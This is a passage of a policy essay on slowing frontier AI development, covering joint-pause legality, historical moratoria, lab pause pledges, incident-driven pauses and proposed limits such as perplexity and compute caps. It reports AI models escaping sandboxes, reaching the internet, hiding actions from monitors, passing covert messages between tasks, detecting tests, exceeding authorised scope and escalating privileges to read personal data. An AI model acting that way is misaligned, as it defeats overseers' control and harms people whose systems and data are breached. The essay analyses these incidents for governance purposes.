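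Companies with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department answers in business review letters, which it relaunched in July. Several labs could, for example, submit a 60-day waiting period with a fixed end date. Most of the Chamber's experts preferred some kind of guidance to an exemption passed by Congress, which would be harder to correct if it turned out badly.

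But a letter gives limited protection. The department can withdraw it, as it did in August with one issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), and it doesn't stop private lawsuits. If labs want firm legal protection for a joint limit on training, they will probably need Congress to pass a law. Requesting a letter would still be an easy way to find out which parts of a plan worry the government.

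### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Even a legal agreement might be unfair to smaller companies. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today "is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a private slowdown would favour the few labs with the most computing power, money and ways to reach customers. The AI company Perplexity said people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

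Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that smaller companies survive by offering something better than the leaders do, and that if they can't, they may have to sell themselves to a leader or close. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, goes further and calls the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Critics on the left have made a similar charge. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

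The smaller companies have money at stake too, but that doesn't make them wrong. If every company had to stop at the level of its own best model, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Customers would have little reason to switch to it, and investors little reason to fund it.

A limit that applied only to the most capable models would have nearly the opposite effect. If nobody could go beyond today's best model, the leaders would have to stop there, while the institute could keep improving until it caught up. Customers would then have more companies to choose from, and the leaders might have to cut their prices. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have their customers and chips, so Frosst's worry would remain, and they might pull ahead again once the limit was lifted. But they would have given up much of the advantage that critics say they want to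 protect.

The cost of complying could also be harder on smaller companies. Suppose every new model needs safety tests that cost $20 million. A lab with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it to test one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. That might push a small company out of the market even if it never built anything dangerous. Exempting less capable models would avoid most of this harm, and would lose little safety if those models really couldn't do much damage.

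A small company can reasonably ask for the chance to catch up, but not for an exemption from a limit that binds everyone else. A model that is too dangerous for OpenAI to build is also too dangerous for Cohere to build, and letting ten more companies reach the frontier would give thieves ten more sets of weights to steal.

The companies with the most to gain should not decide among themselves where that limit is. If Congress set it instead, the labs would not need a deal with each other, and smaller companies could argue their case in public. Large companies would lobby Congress too, but we should be able to learn something about their motives from what they lobby for. A leader that supports a limit on only the most capable models is offering to let its rivals catch up, whereas the same freeze for everybody would keep it in front.

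## Have voluntary limits held?

Unless Congress passes such a law, the main limits on how fast American labs train models are the ones they set for themselves. We can judge such a promise by asking what exactly the company promised, what it had to give up to keep the promise, whether anyone outside could check, and what happened. The same questions apply to two older pauses whose outcomes we know.

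### The biologists and the bomb-makers

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the danger. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium for all seven months.

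The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments required fairly little of scientists. Other biology research continued, and everybody knew a conference on the risks was coming. Governments funded most of the research and could withdraw the money. A scientist who broke the moratorium would also have gained very little without publishing the results, which would have revealed the violation. Hardly anybody was selling products based on the research yet.

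That last condition soon changed. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the American government had not yet certified as safe. The team said it destroyed the results and started again. Rules had replaced the moratorium by then, and the team broke them within three years of Berg's letter, while competing on work that could lead to a valuable drug.

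In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain joined. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well. The three governments tested no more bombs for nearly three years, although American scientists at Los Alamos carried out tiny nuclear experiments that their government decided not to count as tests.

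On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. By early November it had exploded more than 50 bombs, including the most powerful ever. That many tests take longer than two days to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing in mid-September.

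The nuclear test moratorium ended because there was no treaty and no penalty for leaving, so either side could resume testing whenever it saw an advantage. Secret cheating didn't end it, since other countries could detect any large explosion. The negotiators had never agreed on inspections for small underground tests, and France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

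AI companies resemble the biologists at Asilomar in some ways. There are only a few labs, their staff know each other, and many are worried. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the Asilomar conference with keeping research from getting ahead of the understanding of risk, but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones might. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

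The labs' rivalry makes them more like the nuclear powers than the biologists, and they too can prepare during a pause by buying chips and continuing their research. A breach would also be harder to detect, because a lab can start a training run without anyone outside noticing, whereas a biologist's breach would have appeared in a journal and a nuclear test would have registered on a seismograph.

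### The promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to not moving on to more dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also said it would pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its ability to control them. Other labs then published similar policies.

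The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had by then written general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed tests for warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document linked from its list of versions, where few people would look.

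In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This repeats the argument about less careful rivals, which may be correct. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so the argument was equally a reason not to make the promise. The company might reply that it had expected governments to impose limits on everyone by now. Either way, Anthropic never had to give anything up because of the pledge, since it alone decided whether the pledge applied, and it withdrew the pledge without ever having said that it applied.

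Anthropic still paused some of its work that year after dropping the pledge, but other people could no longer rely on its restraint in advance, as a promise is supposed to let them do. Even that autumn, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's share prospectus to mean that it would admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry did.

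### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026. The table leaves out Anthropic's earlier restriction of Mythos.

| Company | What it stopped or put off | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" |
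| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Its models' unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Poor results in internal tests |
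| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks and announced this on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and it restarted those jobs one by one as it secured them. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

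OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring a model's actions now takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model. Unlike the pause, the extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

OpenAI built a trap from the hardest exercises in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and reported the results as evidence that the work had paid off. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. The result is less reassuring because Astra is very good at telling when it is being tested, and OpenAI ran these tests itself. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

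In September, twenty-three days after that restart, another model, a research model, exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its new controls so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. So the summer pause hadn't solved the problem it was meant to, or at least OpenAI had restarted before finishing the work.

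The second pause covered more of the company's work. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. They also found ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed what they found and described the work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

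One discovery helped people with no connection to OpenAI. The developers of Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web, had corrected a flaw in its source code in February without realising that attackers could use it. They had not released a new version, so everyone else was still running the flawed version. After OpenAI told them, they released updates.

In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it knew of no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out harder ways. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI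 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In November Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". OpenAI gave no figure. The two also wrote that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That is a fair complaint, but OpenAI's competitors could make the same one about OpenAI.

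The shelved release is harder to assess. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up the launch was a real sacrifice. But AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so shelving one version doesn't seem to have kept OpenAI from building the next.

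Anthropic was the second leading lab to announce a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Its share prospectus in October gave more details of its models' break-ins during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the break-ins lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. In one, an early model with an impossible task found a stored password, made itself an administrator and read somebody's personal data. Anthropic suspended some security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

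All these training pauses came after something had gone wrong, and all of them ended when the company itself was satisfied. The companies showed that they can react to accidents, which is much better than ignoring them, but reacting afterward doesn't help with a failure that nobody can undo.

### Anthropic's postponed run

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay he announced on 30 November, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic still had some grounds for extra caution. In August it had raised its own assessment of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported.

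Anthropic gave the original and new starting months but not the days. Moving a run from November to January could delay it by up to 13 weeks, and the company promised a delay of at least six. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

During the wait, Anthropic is moving technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring. It has already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second group is around 2% of the company, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but it includes some senior technical leaders. Anthropic now also trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that very few people can use.

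Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead, but it would lose much less than that because its smaller research projects continue.

The 14-day waiting period has barely any record to judge. Anthropic announced it as an experiment three weeks after its latest releases, when the public had no example yet of a model that had waited. The rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, is quite likely both to serve alignment and to make the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or publishing a log of what the new model was used for.

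Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until its filters improve. Customers can at least see whether a model is on sale, but if it isn't, they can't tell whether weak filters are the reason.

### What the labs released in the meantime

Amodei asked the industry to slow down on 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

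According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI during the summer, and he thought Opus 5.5 put the company clearly back in front. Anthropic had therefore probably taken the lead within ten days of calling for a slower race.

The releases aren't strictly hypocritical, since Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, and Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before he published the essay. Holding back a finished model would also do little to address his main worry, that AI will speed up AI research. But the releases do suggest that competition limits how much Anthropic can hold back. In a draft prospectus, it told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz goes further and reads the final version as a plan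 to achieve recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A company following that plan would find it very hard to also pace the frontier.

The other labs' behaviour was mixed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra nine days before the essay, and then shelved GPT-6.1. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access at first. After Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, Mowshowitz described the Google model as still in its evaluation period. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that the industry had no need to slow down together. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but his endorsement didn't require xAI to delay anything.

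A lab's public statements about pacing seem to be a poor guide to what it will release. Anthropic launched three models in two months even though its leader had called for a joint slowdown, while Meta, whose leader was doubtful about the idea, reported a delay.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally binding, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

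Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. This is a sign of compliance, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised before the accord to admit evaluators, so they would presumably have done so anyway.

A change at a company that hadn't already promised one would be better evidence that the accord matters. If xAI or Meta named an external auditor and published the auditor's findings, the accord would probably be part of the reason. But even full compliance wouldn't limit how fast any company trains its models.

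### Is restraint just good publicity?

Tech Trenches puts the sceptics' case well. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which listed among the risks to investors that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

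The stated reason also expanded. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was protecting its model weights and intellectual property from theft, which any company would want to do out of self-interest. By the time of the essay, the stated reason also included improving alignment.

The newsletter adds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic has so many launches and financing events. Between 12 September and 30 November it released models on two dates, filed its prospectus and listed its shares. Of the 80 days in that period, 69 fell within eleven days of one of these events, so if Amodei had chosen his dates at random, they would usually have looked just as suspicious.

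American securities law may also explain the wait until after the listing. It restricts what a company can say in public while preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic cited one of its rules when it announced its first confidential filing in June. But Amodei published his September essay after that filing, so the rules can't have worried him much.

Supporters of the company reply that a delay costs it money even if it also pleases the public. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures. If its next model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost almost $800 million in sales. A company that only wanted publicity could have written the essay without delaying anything.

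However, the publicity could be worth more than the delay costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. But if the essay caused even a hundredth of it, that would be worth about $1.6 billion, twice the lost sales. This assumes Anthropic was worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors thought in May.

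The first disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, though. It appeared in the risk section of a prospectus, next to a warning that such delays could cost revenue and let competitors get ahead, which would be a strange place for it if the delay were mainly an advertisement. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real.

Mixed motives are normal, and a lab that holds back to protect its reputation is still holding back. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had a real choice. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accepts Amodei's worries as sincere because he can find weaknesses in the plan without doubting its author. That seems a sensible way to judge what the labs have done so far.

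Motives matter more for predicting what a lab will do next. If Anthropic is waiting because it thinks the next model is dangerous, it should wait longer when its safety work goes badly. If it is waiting because restraint is popular, it will probably stop when a rival releases a better model and investors get nervous. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

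Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough for it to begin. It could make that decision much more credible by publishing its standards beforehand and letting its embedded evaluators report the planned and actual starting dates. It could do both without a law or a rival's consent.

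## Who should set the limits, and how would they be measured?

Anthropic and OpenAI currently each choose the standard that their own safeguards must meet, and then decide whether they have met it. Many people would rather have Congress make these decisions, or have the whole industry agree on a standard. Others think AI needs no new limits, because customers will avoid unsafe products. Anyone who wants a limit also has to say how to measure it, because an inspector can't directly measure whether a model is "too capable".

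### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles, which Mynavi News summarises:

1. A company would assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts training the model and when its staff start using it, as well as before release. It would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, or even its training or use inside the company.
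3. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and decide which safeguards a model needs at each one. It could block any model that passed a threshold without them.

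The first principle covers internal use because a rule about releases would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

The second and fifth principles both let the government block a model. The second requires officials to judge that a particular model is too dangerous, while the fifth only requires them to establish that it has crossed a threshold and lacks a safeguard, even if no disaster looks imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article, reports that Amodei has CAISI, the American government's existing AI testing body, in mind for this job.

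Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states can be stricter in most areas. In June he was already asking for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, and he said more aggressive rules might follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's lobbying doesn't match Amodei's essay very well. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm, which conflicts with both the fifth principle and the idea of a federal minimum. Anthropic did back state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.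 Amodei now promises to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts it, and suggests testing the promise by having somebody write the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Other critics think even the full plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

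### Standards that companies agree among themselves

Altman and Brockman also want limits, but in their post for OpenAI they write about a common standard and don't mention a law. Their two principles are that there should be limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence becomes, and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold.

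The reason given for the first principle is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitoring, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, and what would happen to a lab that didn't. These gaps are serious because a company has a strong incentive to abandon a standard when a rival does. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

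An independent standards body could fill some of the gaps. Hassabis said in September that Amodei's plan was heading in the right direction but that its details needed work, and one of the harder details is who would run such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an encouraging example from banking. Before America had a central bank, New York's banks policed one another through a clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected it and published the findings, and a bank that failed the inspection faced suspension or expulsion.

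Expulsion from a clearing house was a severe punishment for a bank, which needed it to settle payments with other banks. A lab doesn't depend on its competitors like this. If an AI standards body expelled xAI, xAI could keep training unless its chip suppliers, insurers or customers insisted on membership. A standards body could probably write good technical tests faster than Congress could, but it would need a law, or a supplier with a lot of leverage, to stop a company that ignored the tests.

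### Would customers punish an unsafe company?

In *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, Gonzalez (2026) described a growing rift in the industry over regulation. Altman had called for rules, while Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

The best argument for leaving safety to the market is that customers don't want dangerous products. If an AI agent deletes a company's files or leaks its secrets, the company will switch to a competitor and tell others why. Engineers at the lab also know more about the product than officials do, and can fix it in days. This argument holds for many ordinary failures. A model that won't stay within its instructions, like the one OpenAI shelved in September, would be bad for customers as well as for people who don't use it.

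Customer pressure works much less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Suppose two labs sell equally good models, and one charges 5% more because it runs a filter against requests about biological weapons. An honest customer gets nothing from the filter and can save money by buying the other model. A terrorist will also prefer the other model. The lab with the filter loses both sales, and the people it protects can't take their business elsewhere if they aren't customers. For example, an Australian who relies on Medicare but has never used ChatGPT had no subscription to cancel after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

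Some customers would pay extra out of conscience or to avoid embarrassment, and lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to strangers. But neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills its customers.

The market can fail even when customers are the ones in danger, if they can't see the problem. Airlines had good reason to want safe aircraft, yet two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. The crashes also reflect badly on the American regulator, which had let Boeing check its own aircraft.

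President Trump rejects a slowdown for a different reason, his fear that China would win. His government still used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline in June. So even without an AI law, companies can face government interference, and they can't know in advance what will trigger it. A published threshold and a fixed procedure might suit even a company that dislikes regulation.

### Who has the right to decide?

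The people who bear the risk have the best moral claim to set the limits, but there are 8 billion of them, too many to decide directly. Elected governments can act for some of them, though an American law would bind companies whose mistakes could hurt people in Ghana, who have no vote in American elections. The labs' engineers understand the models best, but they also have the most money at stake.

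Experts should estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, because that is a factual question. How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit, is a question of values, on which an engineer's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. Altman and Brockman seem to agree, since they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because when experts disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or 10%, whoever chooses the experts largely decides whether the risk is judged acceptable.

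American voters seem to want more caution. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% say too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

Wiblin paraphrases the questions, and the exact wording could matter. It is easier to agree to "keep" safety rules than to accept a specific new limit, and neither question, as he describes it, includes a downside such as delayed medicines or a smaller lead over China. Someone who thinks AI is moving too quickly may also be worried about jobs rather than losing control of AI. The polls are good evidence that a politician could support limits without annoying most voters, but they don't show which limits voters would choose.

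The president could also veto a bill that the public supports. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. If they all supported an AI bill, they would still be four senators short of overcoming a filibuster, and eleven senators and up to 40 representatives short of overriding a veto. Wiblin thinks an override is unlikely at today's level of concern. He expects more from narrower measures that both parties like. Congress could, for example, require companies to protect their model weights from the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. This would slow down a lab with poor security, and Congress wouldn't have to vote for a slowdown directly.

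### What if the regulator gets it wrong?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes his view that rules written for companies with large legal teams will let those companies write the rules. Fist and colleagues worry that officials could also make honest mistakes, and they warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

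Hot Air claims that the organisations able to evaluate frontier models belong to the same small movement as Anthropic's founders, with shared funding and close personal ties, so Anthropic's friends would be auditing its competitors. The article exaggerates, but people do move between these organisations. Joe Benton, for instance, left Anthropic to join METR, which has studied Anthropic's progress. But METR has also published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed. It would be sensible to require evaluators to disclose such ties and to bar them from assessing companies where they have recently worked.

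The details of a rule can also favour some companies over others. Hot Air reproduces a critic's complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists counts any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as a frontier model. Today's frontier models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A low threshold could burden companies far from the frontier. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published in June used the same threshold and also required that a company earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A law that kept that condition would exempt most small companies.

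These are good reasons to give a regulator narrow powers and make it publish its decisions, but weaker reasons to have no regulator, since the labs can also make mistakes and have a financial interest in making certain ones.

### What perplexity measures

A regulator or standards body would need a measure on which to base its limits. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

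A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it gives every possible next token a probability. Take a test text of *N* tokens, and let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power.

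Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

The table shows how well each model, after pretraining, predicts OpenAI's own program code. The scores come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where Pachocki makes his case, except for one that Microsoft published in response.

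| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity* | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason usefully step by step |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | Roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

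*Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

Pachocki wants labs to agree not to exceed a certain score until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's chain of thought. He fears that AI could produce a great many new ideas for pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research won't keep up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

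Perplexity remains informative even when models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, so researchers can use it to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. But Pachocki himself lists four problems with it.

Scores from different labs are hard to compare because labs use different test texts and training data and split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a sentence into ten tokens and another splits it into five, the second will have twice the log-perplexity even when both assign the whole sentence the same probability. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both models used the same tokens and Microsoft had access to the same test text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests averaging over bytes of text instead of tokens, which would correct for tokenization but not for different test texts or training data.

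Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knew beforehand that skill in mathematics would appear at about 0.76, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts.

The lowest possible score is unknown too, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 covers half the remaining distance if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. So an agency that spaced its thresholds evenly might allow much bigger jumps in intelligence between the later ones.

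The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the industry had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the rule.

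Perplexity would therefore be a poor limit by itself, but it might be useful as an early warning alongside tests of what models can do. Mowshowitz wants every lab to publish its perplexity scores for that reason. He thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends.

### Limiting computing power instead

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that computing power is easier to control than data or ideas because people can detect it, count it and withhold it, and because very few companies make the necessary chips. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, but they can't find an algorithm that way.

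Such a limit also means officials don't have to judge how dangerous a model is. Two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that if an agency approved models case by case, companies might continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A rule that leaves less room for judgement is also harder for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

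Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that this kind of risk-based limit would be ideal if the government ran it well. Labs would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. Under a cap on computing power, a lab that chose such an algorithm would only fall behind.

A fixed cap also gets looser as algorithms improve. If labs learned to get twice as much from each chip every year, the cap would allow twice as much progress in the second year, so an agency would have to keep lowering it. The agency would also have to decide which work counts as AI research, and labs would be tempted to describe much of their work as something else. A cap would shrink the United States' lead over China, though probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese labs depend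 so much on following American ones.

The AI Futures Project seems right about the near future. If testers couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, an agency that has to judge Astra's successors will often be guessing. But nobody can tell from a chip count when it is safe to lift the cap, so somebody still has to judge the models.

### Waiting periods and safety cases

A waiting period is easier to check than either of these. An evaluator needs the date when training ended and a record of what the model has done since. The difficulty is deciding which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and therefore have to wait. A lab could split a big improvement into five small ones, none significant by itself, and never wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

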